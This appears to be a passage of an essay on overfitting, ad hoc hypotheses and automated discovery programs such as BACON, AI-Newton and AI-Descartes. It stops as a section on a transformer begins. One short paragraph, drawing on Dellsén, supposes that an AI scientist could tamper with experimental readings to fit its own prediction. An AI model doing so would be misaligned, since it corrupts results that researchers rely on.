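Scientists of Le Verrier's time tried a handful of hypotheses, each of which cost months of calculation. A program can try thousands in an afternoon, and the usual penalties do not allow for this. Suppose that it tests 1,000 patches, each of which adds one adjustable number to a model, that none of them corresponds to anything real, and that their effects on the fit are independent. In a reasonably large data set, each useless number raises twice the log-likelihood by a random amount that behaves like $Z^2$, the square of a standard normal variable. The Akaike criterion accepts a patch if this gain exceeds 2, and

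$$P(Z^2>2)\approx 0.157,$$

so about 157 of the 1,000 pass. Four useless patches are already enough for roughly an even chance that one gets through. A related score, the Bayesian information criterion, replaces $2k$ with $k\log n$ for $n$ data points. With 100 points it demands a gain of 4.6, and still lets through about 32.

The best of the 1,000 patches typically raises twice the log-likelihood by about 11, which makes the data about 245 times more probable with the patch than without it. If no other patch had been tried, a gain that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. A program that keeps all 157 patches that pass does even worse. Their fitted values are pure noise, and on an equally large set of new data they lower twice the log-likelihood by about 570. Yet adding them improves the Akaike score by about 260, which should mean better predictions.

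Statisticians have long known this problem from human research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that Mayo discusses, a study that compared many infant experiences, including nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. Under Mayo's standard of severity, a correlation found by searching through all the pairs has not passed a severe test, because the search would probably have found something even if no real correlation existed. Fatollahi and Alishahi extend their requirement to this case too. Researchers can violate it by adding candidates they had no particular reason to consider, even if they don't tailor any model to the data.

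If someone reports the number of patches tried, $N$, a rough correction is to add $2\log N$ to the gain that the winner must achieve. For 1,000 patches this adds 13.8, so with the Akaike penalty the winner must gain 15.8. The best of 1,000 useless patches does so about 7 per cent of the time. Minimum description length gives the same correction, because specifying one of 1,000 patches takes about 10 bits, which is equal to 13.8 on this scale. The correction grows slowly with $N$, reaching 27.6 for a million patches, while the best of a million useless patches typically gains about 24. A fairly large real effect can therefore pass the corrected threshold even after a very large search, provided that the person judging it knows how many patches were tried.

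$N$ can be hard to determine. A thousand patches that differ only in the fourth decimal place amount to about one attempt, so a raw count can be too high. It can also be too low, because a language model may generate and discard ideas that nobody logs, and people may rerun a program with different settings until they like the result. In such cases, a test on data held out from both the program and its builders is a safer check than any formula. The test no longer works if the program tries 1,000 patches on those data and keeps the best, because the data have then become part of the search.

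### Whether the search should count

Long before Leplin criticised use-novelty, philosophers objected to letting the weight of evidence depend on when or how someone found a theory. John Stuart Mill said that successful predictions impress the ignorant, and found it strange that scientific thinkers stressed them. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, which deserves the credit, and that a mere guess gains nothing from having come first. Colin Howson argued that a theory's content is fixed and either agrees with a given fact or does not, so it makes no sense to say that the way someone constructed the theory left the fact no chance of refuting it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, reports that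 philosophers widely reject the claim that prediction is better in itself. On the more popular view, prediction is a symptom of some other merit, such as the reliable method in Maher's coin-tossing example.

This objection is largely right about an ideal reasoner, who would have given every possible patch a prior probability before seeing any data. Suppose such a reasoner thinks there is an even chance that one of the 1,000 patches is real, and finds them all equally plausible. Each patch then has a prior probability of 1 in 2,000. The best one's factor of 245 still leaves it about four times less likely than no patch at all, before any Ockham factor is applied. The reasoner doesn't need to know when or in what order the program tried the patches. But someone who sees only the winning patch can't work out its prior without knowing how many were tried, since it could have come from a pool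 of three or of a million. By the same logic, testing a million fudges of Newton's theory does not count against general relativity, because Einstein's prediction did not come out of that pool.

A forum post, *Why Can't We Hypothesize After the Fact?*, argues that perfect judges of simplicity could safely choose a theory after seeing all the data. Real judges cannot weigh every possible explanation, so it is reasonable to test a few on data that did not shape them. One reply argues that misjudged simplicity may not be the main problem. It says that people start from one idea and change it step by step, rather than drawing at random from all the hypotheses that fit, so their search may get stuck in a bad region for reasons unrelated to length or the number of parameters. If that is right, a search program may have biases of its own that no general penalty corrects.

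Dellsén adds, however, that accommodation has an advantage where people may have tampered with the data. A scientist who already has a hypothesis has a motive to adjust new measurements to fit it, but nobody can have falsified old measurements to support a hypothesis that did not yet exist. Dellsén has human fraud in mind, but the point also applies to an AI scientist that proposes a posit, runs the experiment and processes the readings. Its predictions are free of overfitting only if it cannot influence the readings.

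## BACON and AI-Newton: programs that defined mass for themselves

Penalties for extra parameters depend on how many numbers a hypothesis can adjust. Counting the further measurements those numbers have to fit is just as useful. BACON (Carnegie Mellon University, around 1980) and AI-Newton (Peking University, 2025) make this count easy to follow, because each program arrived at a definition of mass that nobody had given it.

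### A number for each block

BACON, named after Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century advocate of induction, is a series of programs by Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Herbert Simon and, later, Jan Żytkow. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) describes a version that recovered several laws of physics using a few simple rules. If two quantities rise together, the program computes their ratio. If one falls as the other rises, it computes their product. If a quantity stays nearly constant, it proposes this as a law. The program treats each new ratio or product as a measured quantity and continues the search. From the planets' distances $D$ from the Sun and their periods $P$, BACON computes $D/P$, then $D^2/P$, then $D^3/P^2$. The last is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

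These rules need numbers, so they don't help when a result depends on which object the experimenter uses. Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, explain how BACON.4 deals with this, taking as their example pairs of blocks joined by a stretched spring. When someone lets go, the two blocks accelerate towards each other. The ratio of their accelerations doesn't depend on how far the spring was stretched, but it varies from pair to pair.

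Let $K_{XY}$ be the acceleration of block X divided by that of block Y, ignoring direction. In the example, pairing block A with B, C, D and E gives ratios of 1.20, 0.80, 1.60 and 1.80. BACON.4 assigns each of the four partners a number $M$ equal to its ratio, so $M_B=1.20$, $M_C=0.80$ and so on. Simon and colleagues call such a number an intrinsic property.

So far the numbers are true by construction. Dividing each $K$ by the matching $M$ gives 1.0 four times, and would have done so for any four ratios at all. But BACON.4 then pairs B with C, D and E, which gives 0.667, 1.33 and 1.50. When it divides these by the values of $M$ it has already stored, the answer is 0.833 every time, and no definition guaranteed that. Since 0.833 is $1/M_B$, the results fit a single law,

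$$K_{XY}=\frac{M_Y}{M_X},$$

where block A has a mass of 1. This is a form of the conservation of momentum, and $M$ is what physicists call inertial mass.

### Counting the checks

Only the ratios of the masses matter, so one block can serve as the unit, which leaves $n-1$ adjustable masses for $n$ blocks. The blocks form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each with its own acceleration ratio. The number of ratios left over as checks is therefore

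$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}-(n-1)=\frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{2}.$$

| Blocks | Acceleration ratios | Adjustable masses | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 36 |

Measuring only two blocks can't test the masses, because some mass for the second block will fit any ratio the experimenter finds. With three blocks, the ratio for A and C must equal the ratio for A and B times the ratio for B and C. In the example, $1.20\times 0.667=0.80$. Simon and colleagues call this property transitivity and say it is what the masses add to a list of ratios. Five blocks give six checks. Three are the ratios for B that BACON.4 compared with its stored values, and the other three are predictions that the ratios for CD, CE and DE will be 2.0, 2.25 and 1.125.

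These checks would be hard to pass by luck. If blocks had no masses and the ratio for a new pair could fall anywhere between a half and two, with equal chances on a logarithmic scale, it would come within 1 per cent of the predicted value about once in 70 attempts. Six such agreements in a row would happen about once in a hundred billion attempts. This assumes that the six are independent, which could be false if a fault in the apparatus affected every pair.

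Instead of giving each block a mass, a program could store a separate constant for each pair. With five blocks, ten constants would fit any ten ratios, so this version is an ad hoc patch. But some properties do belong to pairs. Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1982), in *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws*, give the example of the coefficient of friction, which depends on both surfaces in contact. Their program BACON.5 therefore compares the numbers it obtains under different conditions. If it finds a linear relation between them, it uses them more widely, and if not, it uses them only under the original conditions. A proposed intrinsic property can fail this comparison, so passing is some evidence for it.

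The same report applies the method to electric circuits. Connecting each of three batteries to each of three wires gives nine currents. BACON.5 takes the first battery's currents as the conductances of the wires and finds that the second battery's currents are all 1.144 times as large and the third's all 1.600 times as large. With the first battery's voltage fixed as the unit, the three conductances and two remaining voltages make five adjustable numbers, so four of the nine currents are checks. But Langley and colleagues had calculated the currents from Ohm's law, so the checks could not fail. The exercise tested whether the program could find a law in the data, not whether the law was true.

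### Specific heat

The real history of specific heat is a better guide to how such a number gains support. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, describe experiments from the early eighteenth century in which Daniel Fahrenheit mixed liquids at different temperatures. Mercury is much heavier than water, yet it affected the final temperature less than an equal volume of water did. Around 1760 the chemist Joseph Black accounted for this by giving each substance a number $c$, its specific heat. The final temperature is then

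$$T_f=\frac{c_1m_1T_1+c_2m_2T_2}{c_1m_1+c_2m_2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the starting temperatures.

Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, follow BACON through the same problem. Taking water as 1, they give mercury a specific heat of 0.0332 and ethyl alcohol 0.456. One mixture with water fixes each value. If equal masses of water at 20 degrees and mercury at 100 reach 22.6 degrees when mixed, mercury's specific heat must be about 0.033. Mixing mercury with alcohol then tests the stored values. For equal masses, with the alcohol at 20 degrees and the mercury at 100, the predicted temperature is 25.4 degrees, with nothing left to adjust. Langley and Zytkow draw the same distinction within the program, calling the relation between a specific heat and the measurement that defined it tautological, while its relations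 to other measurements "are not guaranteed to hold and so have empirical content".

Black made all these checks by mixing liquids, so a single source of error, such as heat leaking into the vessel, could distort every result in a similar way. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, there was no independent way to estimate specific heats until 1819, when Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit showed that specific heats are roughly inversely proportional to atomic weights. Chemists worked out atomic weights by weighing and measuring the substances that take part in reactions, so heat leaking into Black's vessel would not affect them.

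Neither kind of check explains what specific heat is. At this stage it is close to an intervening variable, a number that summarises how a substance behaves in mixtures. BACON.4 has a similar limit in chemistry. It finds that water contains two units of hydrogen for each unit of oxygen, but Simon and colleagues do not credit it with an atomic theory, because nothing in the program represents atoms that a reaction could rearrange. Current AI systems show the same gap between laws and mechanisms. MechBench, a benchmark from Tsinghua University, scores the two separately, according to 机器之心's Chinese technology news report *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026). OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6-sol, recovered 35 per cent of the laws in the core set but only 13.75 per cent of the mechanisms behind them.

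### How AI-Newton records a measurement

In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of reusable properties to a much larger set of experiments. Their system's knowledge base has two parts. One holds the experiments, describing the objects, how they are connected and what the system can vary. The other holds what the system has worked out so far: symbols, concepts defined with those symbols, and laws that relate the concepts. AI-Newton can observe only positions, distances, spring lengths and time.

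Velocity can be defined by a formula, as the rate at which position changes with time, but mass can't be defined this way because it can't be calculated from a ball's path through empty space. AI-Newton instead stores a procedure for measuring mass. In one run, this amounted to hanging the ball from a particular spring and subtracting the spring's natural length from its stretched length. Whenever another experiment involves the mass of a ball, the system has to use the value from this procedure. It cannot choose a new mass to make the new experiment come out right, a restriction that did not apply to the hidden variable in the water tank.

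In each trial, AI-Newton selects one experiment and a few concepts, favouring those that have recently produced results or that it has seldom tried. It begins with short time limits, so simple experiments come first. It then searches for combinations of the concepts that stay constant or equal zero, deletes any law that follows from simpler ones, and turns conserved quantities into new concepts. If a relation also holds in several other experiments, it becomes a candidate for a general law.

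Fang and colleagues tested AI-Newton on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes. These ranged from a single ball in free motion to orbiting bodies and a rotating arrangement of four balls and four springs. The simulator solved the equations of motion and added random errors to the results. In runs of up to 1,200 trials, AI-Newton found on average about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law, the law of gravitation and the conservation of energy. It still found the important laws when Fang and colleagues removed some of the experiments at random. This is close to the test suggested by Worrall's later position, which is to rerun a search without a given result and see whether the posit still appears. A stricter version would also check the laws against the experiments left out.

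### Two routes to mass

In some runs AI-Newton defined mass by how far a ball stretches a spring, and in others by how fast a ball on a spring oscillates. The system can detect that the two definitions agree. This is a different sort of check from comparing more pairs of blocks, because the two procedures rely on different physical effects. A hanging ball comes to rest where the pull of the spring balances its weight. If the spring has stiffness $k$, stretches by $\Delta L$, and gravity has strength $g$, then

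$$k\,\Delta L=m_{\text{grav}}\,g.$$

The mass here is gravitational mass, which determines how heavily the ball hangs. A ball oscillating on the same spring along a smooth horizontal table has an angular frequency $\omega$ (2π times the number of oscillations per second) given by

$$\omega^2=\frac{k}{m_{\text{inert}}}.$$

This mass is inertial mass, which determines how strongly the ball resists acceleration. Gravity plays no part in the motion. Multiplying the two results gives

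$$\Delta L\,\omega^2=g\,\frac{m_{\text{grav}}}{m_{\text{inert}}}.$$

If the two masses are always proportional, the left side must be the same for every ball. A single ball, like a single pair of blocks, can't test this, but $n$ balls give $n-1$ checks. For example, a ball that stretches the spring twice as far as another should take about 1.41 times as long per oscillation. In suitable units the two masses are equal, and $\Delta L\,\omega^2$ should then match the value of $g$ from free fall, which AI-Newton also finds. Both procedures use the same spring, so an irregular one could distort both results.

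The agreement in AI-Newton's data was nonetheless guaranteed, because Newtonian equations of motion use the same $m$ for weight and for inertia. Newton had to test this on real materials, using pendulums. He relied on a theorem, quoted on the website MathPages, that for pendulums of equal length the quantity of matter is proportional to the weight times the square of the period. He hung equal weights of gold, silver, lead, glass, sand and other materials in matching boxes and found that they swung in time with each other. He judged that he would have seen a difference of one part in a thousand.

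Some philosophers doubt that the equality of inertial and gravitational mass is an ordinary empirical fact. *Is the Equality between the Inertial and the Gravitational Mass Empirically Falsifiable?* (Zabaleta Imaz, 2018) follows a suggestion of Einstein's and interprets the equality as structural. It may well be part of the structure of general relativity, but Newton's boxes could still have swung out of step, which would have been a reason not to adopt a theory with that structure. AI-Newton keeps one of the two definitions of mass and drops the other as redundant. This is sensible, but it discards the most interesting result, since Einstein took the equality as a starting point for general relativity.

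### Adding potential energy

When balls collide elastically, their total kinetic energy, the sum of $\tfrac12 mv^2$, is the same afterwards as before. AI-Newton finds this and proposes it as a general law. The law fails for a ball on a spring, which stops at each end of its swing and moves fastest in the middle. When a general law holds in several experiments but not in the current one, AI-Newton tries adding simple terms to the law. Here it adds the elastic potential energy $\tfrac12 kx^2$, where $x$ is the stretch of the spring. (The system's own convention differs from the textbook one by a factor of 2.) Later it adds similar terms for gravity near the ground and between celestial bodies.

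This looks likely to produce ad hoc patches. The mathematician Henri Poincaré raised a related worry about the conservation of energy in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902). He pointed out that if we put no limits on what counts as energy, the law means only that something remains constant. Whenever the known forms of energy didn't sum to a constant, a physicist could call the difference a new form, so no experiment could ever contradict the law.

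For a single recording, it is easy to invent a term that keeps the total energy constant. If $T(t)$ is the kinetic energy at time $t$, one can define $V(t)=E-T(t)$ for any constant $E$, and $T+V$ is then constant for any motion, even that of a ball pushed around by hand. But this $V$ has a separate value for every reading, whereas AI-Newton's term depends only on the spring's stretch and has one coefficient, the spring constant $k$. It implies that the ball has the same speed every time it passes a given point, whichever way it is moving. Suppose that a 1-kilogram ball released from a stretch of 10 centimetres reaches 1 metre per second. That fixes $k$ at 100 newtons per metre. The term then predicts that the same ball will reach 2 metres per second from a stretch of 20 centimetres, and that a 4-kilogram ball released from 20 centimetres will reach 1 metre per second. AI-Newton has even less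 freedom to adjust the term, since it already has a recorded procedure for measuring $k$.

The potential energies also appear in AI-Newton's version of Newton's second law,

$$m\mathbf a+\nabla V_k+\nabla V_g=0,$$

where $\mathbf a$ is the ball's acceleration, $V_k$ and $V_g$ are the elastic and gravitational potential energies, and $\nabla$ gives the rate at which each changes with position. Whether this is a further test depends on the motion. Along a straight line, differentiating $\tfrac12mv^2+V(x)=E$ with respect to time gives $v\,(ma+dV/dx)=0$. The second law therefore follows from conservation of energy whenever the ball is moving, and provides no new check. In three dimensions the same step gives only

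$$\mathbf v\cdot(m\mathbf a+\nabla V)=0.$$

This determines how the ball speeds up or slows down along its path, but it allows any force at right angles to the path. A magnetic field, for example, bends the path of a moving charge without changing its energy. The second law excludes such extra forces in these experiments. A term that AI-Newton added to balance a sum must therefore also predict how the ball's path curves, which is the best reason to regard it as more than a patch.

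The experiments were an easy test of the rule, however. They involve three types of force, all of which have a potential energy, so there was always a suitable term to find. With friction, the ball would pass the same point more slowly on each swing, and no function of its position could keep the sum constant. Physicists solved this by counting heat as energy, and James Joule gave them independent grounds for doing so when he showed with a thermometer that a given amount of work always produces the same amount of heat. *BACON.5* (Langley, Bradshaw and Simon, 1981) lists Joule's law among the program's rediscoveries. AI-Newton could also deal with friction in a less informative way. Each of its general laws applies to a stated set of experiments, so the system can keep a law by leaving out an experiment that doesn't fit.

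### What the designers supplied

The obvious objection is that people had done most of the work before either program started. In *The Search for Regularity*, Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984) acknowledge that the programmer gives BACON the relevant variables. In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) criticize AI models, including BACON, that start from hand-coded representations and so leave out making sense of complex data. Kepler had to decide which of many astronomical quantities to compare, while BACON received a column of distances and a column of periods. Its designers also supplied the category of intrinsic property, and in the block experiment they told it that the same block could take either place in a pair.

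AI-Newton started with more than BACON did. Fang and colleagues chose its observables, its mathematical operations and its three kinds of concept (changing quantities, intrinsic properties and universal constants), though they describe it as working without prior physical knowledge. One operation finds how a quantity changes with position for a ball confined to a slope, and they defined it so that the result points along the surface. Applied to gravitational energy, it gives the part of the ball's weight that acts down the slope. This definition is sensible, but it builds in the assumption that a smooth surface pushes only at right angles to itself.

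Simon and colleagues acknowledged in 1981 that until a program like BACON makes a substantial new discovery, someone can always claim that the programmers put the knowledge in. They knew of no formal procedure for settling the matter and wrote that one can only search the program for ad hoc assumptions. They judged BACON reasonably free of them. In its favour, BACON used the same few rules to recover laws of planetary motion, electricity, heat and chemistry.

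A better reply is that the designers supplied the category but not the result of the checks. Allowing a program to give every block a number doesn't make the number found with block A work for blocks B and C, and a coefficient of friction would fail that check. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that these programs discovered mass unaided, but much weaker against using their checks to judge a posit. A program also has to be able to act on a failed check, and Simon and colleagues admit that BACON.4 cannot recover once it has generalised too far.

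## AI-Descartes: checking a fitted formula against background theory

BACON and AI-Newton tested a number by reusing it on further measurements. When data are scarce, one can instead check a fitted formula against what physicists already know about the system. *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021; final version in *Nature Communications*, 2023) describes a program that automates this check. Earlier programs could constrain a formula's shape, for example by requiring that it never go negative. AI-Descartes takes a list of axioms, or statements of background theory, which may mention quantities that nobody has measured.

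AI-Descartes first uses symbolic regression to find several formulas that fit the data. A theorem prover then tries to derive each formula from the axioms. If it can't, the program calculates how far the formula's predictions are from those the axioms imply.

### Kepler's third law for two stars

Suppose that two stars of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ orbit their common centre of mass at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from it. Apart from a requirement that the masses, distances and period be positive, the axioms are

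$$m_1d_1=m_2d_2,\qquad d=d_1+d_2,\qquad F_g=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{d^2},$$
$$F_c=m_2d_2w^2,\qquad F_g=F_c,\qquad p=\frac{2\pi}{w}.$$

The background axioms define the centre of mass and the separation $d$, give the gravitational force $F_g$ and the centrifugal force $F_c$, set them equal, and relate the period $p$ to the angular frequency $w$. The data contain only the masses, the separation and the period.

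The law follows in three steps. The first two axioms give $d_2=m_1d/(m_1+m_2)$. Setting the forces equal then gives $w^2=G(m_1+m_2)/d^3$, and the last axiom turns this into

$$p=\sqrt{\frac{4\pi^2d^3}{G(m_1+m_2)}},$$

or $p=\sqrt{d^3/(m_1+m_2)}$ in suitable units. From measurements of binary stars, symbolic regression produced three candidates:

| Candidate formula for $p$ | Largest error against the data | Largest distance from the theory at the data points |
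|---|---|---|
| A long expression with terms such as $1/(d^2m_1^2)$ and $m_1^3m_2^2$ | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| $\left(\sqrt{d^3}+m_1^3m_2/\sqrt d\right)/\sqrt{m_1+m_2}$ | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| $\sqrt{d^3/(0.9967m_1+m_2)}$ | 0.53% | 0.08% |

The reasoning step favours $\sqrt{d^3/(0.9967m_1+m_2)}$, even though this formula fits the data worst. The long expression fits best because it also fits the errors in the measured periods, which differ from Kepler's law by about half a per cent.

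Cornelio and colleagues call the distance from the theory the reasoning error. For a formula $f$, its main version is

$$\beta(f)=\max_{x\in S}\frac{|f(x)-f_B(x)|}{|f_B(x)|},$$

where $f_B$ is the function that the axioms imply and $S$ is a set of conditions. Nobody has to write out $f_B$, because the prover can work with whatever values of $p$ satisfy the axioms. The table takes $S$ to be the data points. A stricter version takes every combination of values within the range of the data, and here the favoured formula's error is 0.2 per cent. The prover ran out of time on the other two. Cornelio and colleagues also widened the range of each variable by a factor of ten, to see whether the formula treats that variable correctly. Only the favoured formula passed for both masses and the separation.

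Checking a formula between the data points can reveal large errors. One candidate for planets around other stars came within about 16 per cent of every measured period, but elsewhere in the same range its error was more than 550 times the correct value. For the Solar System, the program found $p=\sqrt{0.1319\,d^3}$, which is accurate to 0.7 per cent but leaves out mass. The formula works without mass because every planet orbits the same Sun and adds very little to the total mass. Around a star four times as heavy as the Sun, a planet would take only half as long to complete an orbit as the formula predicts. The axioms reveal the omission, which further measurements of the same planets would hardly do.

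None of these candidates follows exactly from the axioms. The favoured formula contains 0.9967 where the law has 1, and a constant fitted to noisy data will almost never equal the exact value. A yes-or-no test of derivability would therefore have rejected all of them.

### Sites on a surface

Some constants have no exact value for the theory to supply. In Irving Langmuir's theory of how gas sticks to a surface, the surface has a fixed number of sites, $S_0$, and each holds at most one molecule. Molecules arrive at a rate proportional to the pressure $p$ and the number of empty sites, and leave at a rate proportional to the number of full ones. When the rates balance, the amount of gas on the surface is

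$$q=\frac{S_0Kp}{1+Kp},$$

where $K$ depends on the material and the gas. AI-Descartes replaces each fitted number with an unknown, then asks whether some value of the unknown makes the formula follow from the axioms.

For methane on mica, AI-Descartes proved that $q=p/(0.00927p+0.0759)$ has the right form. Comparing it with the theory's formula shows that 0.00927 is $1/S_0$, where $S_0$ is the amount of gas the surface can hold, here about 108 units. The fitted constant therefore describes a property of the surface, which an experimenter could look for another way to measure. Another candidate fitted better, with a largest error of 5 per cent instead of 13, but it predicts a negative amount of gas at very low pressure.

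For isobutane on silicalite, a porous crystal, the formula with one kind of site misses the data by up to 51 per cent. Another candidate misses by at most 10 per cent, and rearranging it gives Langmuir's formula for a surface with two kinds of site. The two kinds hold similar amounts of gas, but one binds it several hundred times more strongly. Someone who had written axioms for only one kind of site would have rejected the better formula, and with it the plausible posit of a second kind. Cornelio and colleagues wrote axioms for several kinds of site, but the prover ran out of time before confirming that the formula matched them.

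### AI-Hilbert and faulty axioms

AI-Descartes assumes that its axioms are complete and consistent, and uses them only after the search for formulas. Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, use them during the search. Their system, AI-Hilbert, writes a law as a polynomial equation $q=0$ and minimises

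$$\sum_i|q(x_i)|+\lambda\,d(q),$$

where the sum measures the misfit to the data points $x_i$, $d(q)$ is the distance from the axioms, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. Here the distance compares the coefficients of $q$ with those of the nearest polynomial that the axioms imply.

If the distance is zero, AI-Hilbert also produces a proof that anyone can check by multiplying out. Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI Noether*, give a small example of such a proof. The axioms $x^2-ay^2=0$ and $by-z=0$ imply $b^2x^2-az^2=0$, because

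$$b^2x^2-az^2=b^2(x^2-ay^2)+a(by+z)(by-z).$$

The quantity $y$ links the two axioms but doesn't appear in the law, so it could be something that nobody has measured.

Data can make up for missing axioms. Cory-Wright and colleagues generated error-free data from Kepler's law and counted how many points AI-Hilbert needed to recover the law. It needed 71 points without any axioms and 46 when only the centre-of-mass axiom was missing.

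Contradictory axioms are more dangerous, because a contradiction implies everything. A program that could use all of them could derive any formula and report a distance of zero. AI-Hilbert therefore limits how many axioms a derivation may use and picks the set whose law fits the data best. In one test, Cory-Wright and colleagues added a false axiom to the correct ones for Kepler's law. The false axiom was AI-Descartes' own formula for planets around other stars, which ignores the planet's mass. Using data on binary stars, AI-Hilbert excluded this axiom and recovered the law. In another test, they added the Newtonian assumption that light picks up the speed of its source. Using data from moving clocks, AI-Hilbert excluded this assumption and recovered Einstein's formula for time dilation. But Cory-Wright and colleagues had specified how many axioms to drop, and in the clock test also which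 two were suspect. Researchers facing a real conflict between theory and data would have to work this out themselves.

In a later review, *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue that checking hypotheses has become the bottleneck, since AI systems can propose them faster than people can verify them. They note that AI-Descartes can combine any formula generator with any prover, whereas AI-Hilbert makes more use of the theory but handles only polynomials and, in some cases, ratios of them. They acknowledge that both systems apply only to certain problems in the physical sciences. Biologists rely less on explicit quantitative laws, and even physicists have no agreed set of axioms, because quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity conflict.

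### Ad hoc as incoherent

Both programs are built on the assumption that a formula deserves more trust if accepted theory gives a reason to expect it. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, defines ad hocness by the lack of such a reason, and *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018) develops the account at book length. On this definition, a hypothesis added to save a theory from awkward data is ad hoc if the data support it but neither the theory nor accepted background theories give a good reason to believe it. Deriving the hypothesis from the theory is the most straightforward way to supply a reason, but an explanation can also do so. The theory that supplies the reason must have empirical support, or anyone could invent one for the purpose. Schindler's definition resembles ad hoc₃, a sense he takes from Lakatos, but ad hoc₃ refers to a research programme's guiding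 ideas.

Schindler uses the example of Venus, which never appears more than 47 degrees from the Sun. In Ptolemy's astronomy, Venus moves on a small circle whose centre travels around the Earth. Astronomers had to stipulate that this centre always stays on the line between the Earth and the Sun, and nothing else in the theory explained why. In Copernicus's system, Venus orbits the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so it can't appear far from the Sun.

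Unlike Popper and Lakatos, Schindler considers independent evidence neither necessary nor sufficient to clear a hypothesis of being ad hoc. Physicists had called the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass, ad hoc because it has many adjustable numbers and features that no deeper theory explains. The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 did not resolve these complaints. Schindler also says that the Neptune hypothesis was never ad hoc, because Newtonian mechanics gave astronomers good reason to expect another planet.

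However, Newtonian mechanics gave them much the same reason to expect Vulcan. Schindler's definition can also count a true hypothesis as ad hoc. Copernicus had to assume that the stars are much farther away than astronomers believed, because nobody could see them shift as the Earth moved. His assumption was true, but Schindler counts it as ad hoc because it clashed with the accepted theories of the time. Schindler's definition, like Scott's, is only as good a guide to the truth as the accepted theories it relies on.

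### Planck's quantum

Max Planck's work on heat radiation in 1900 is the hardest case for a coherence test. In classical physics, each way that radiation can vibrate inside a hot cavity has an average energy of $kT$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The number of ways grows with the square of the frequency, so the total energy should be infinite, a result that physicists later named the ultraviolet catastrophe. Planck fitted the measured spectrum by assuming that energy comes in steps of $h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the frequency and $h$ is a new constant. The average energy is then lower than the classical value by the factor

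$$\frac{u}{e^{u}-1},\qquad u=\frac{h\nu}{kT}.$$

Given classical axioms, AI-Descartes would have found Planck's formula close to the theory only at low frequencies, where $u$ is small. The reasoning error is about 5 per cent at $u=0.1$ but 99.95 per cent at $u=10$, roughly the value for green light from a hot lamp filament. The check would therefore have rejected one of the most important posits in physics. AI-Hilbert could not have written the formula as a polynomial.

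Schindler accepts that Planck's hypothesis was ad hoc, and notes that physicists worked for decades on a theory that would explain it. He concludes that scientists may use an ad hoc hypothesis when no other hypothesis fits the data. A survey, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), describes background theory as constraining which equations are "meaningful". That is too strong, since Planck's equation was meaningful before any theory implied it. Independent evidence distinguished it from a patch. In 1916 Robert Millikan measured $h$ using the electrons that light knocks out of metals, and got nearly the same value as Planck.

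*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) suggests recognising such cases by the size of the contradiction, since revised assumptions can absorb small discrepancies but an unbounded one requires new axioms. An infinite prediction is a strong warning, but the tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit also required a new theory of gravity. The pattern of disagreement may be more informative than its size. Planck's formula agrees with the classical formula at low frequencies, where the classical formula works, and departs from it where it fails. There is no reason to expect a fitting error to follow this pattern.

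### When a derivation fails

If the prover finds a case that satisfies the axioms but not the formula, the two conflict. The formula may be false, an axiom may be false, or a fitted constant may be slightly off, in which case the reasoning error will usually be small. If the prover runs out of time, the result is inconclusive, and no procedure can settle every question in the kind of logic AI-Descartes uses. A conflict between the axioms and every well-fitting candidate can be evidence against an axiom. All the formulas that AI-Descartes fitted to the moving-clock data were incompatible with the Newtonian assumption about light, which counted against the assumption and not the formulas.

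The axioms may also be true but incomplete. AI-Noether, built by Srivastava and colleagues, takes a formula that doesn't follow from the axioms and looks for an extra axiom that would make it follow. When they removed the law of gravitation from a five-axiom version of the Kepler problem, AI-Noether recovered it from Kepler's law and the other four axioms, although the data contain no forces. It recovered each of the five axioms when only that one was missing, but succeeded in 5 of 10 cases when two or three were missing.

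An axiom found in this way still needs an independent test, because the program chose it to make the formula derivable, and other axioms would often do the same. In the example above, suppose scientists know the law $b^2x^2=az^2$ and the axiom $x^2=ay^2$, but can't measure $y$. The missing axiom could be $by=z$, $by=-z$ or $a=0$. Measurements of $a$ might rule out the last, but choosing between the other two requires further evidence about $y$.

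## A transformer that predicted orbits without a law of gravity

BACON, AI-Newton and AI-Descartes write out formulas, so anyone can see which quantities they posit. A neural network predicts with millions of numerical weights, and any posit it has is a pattern in its internal activity. It might predict the planets' positions by calculating a force or by a shortcut that involves no force, and the forecasts could look the same. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether what a network learned from predicting orbits would help it with a different task governed by the same physics.

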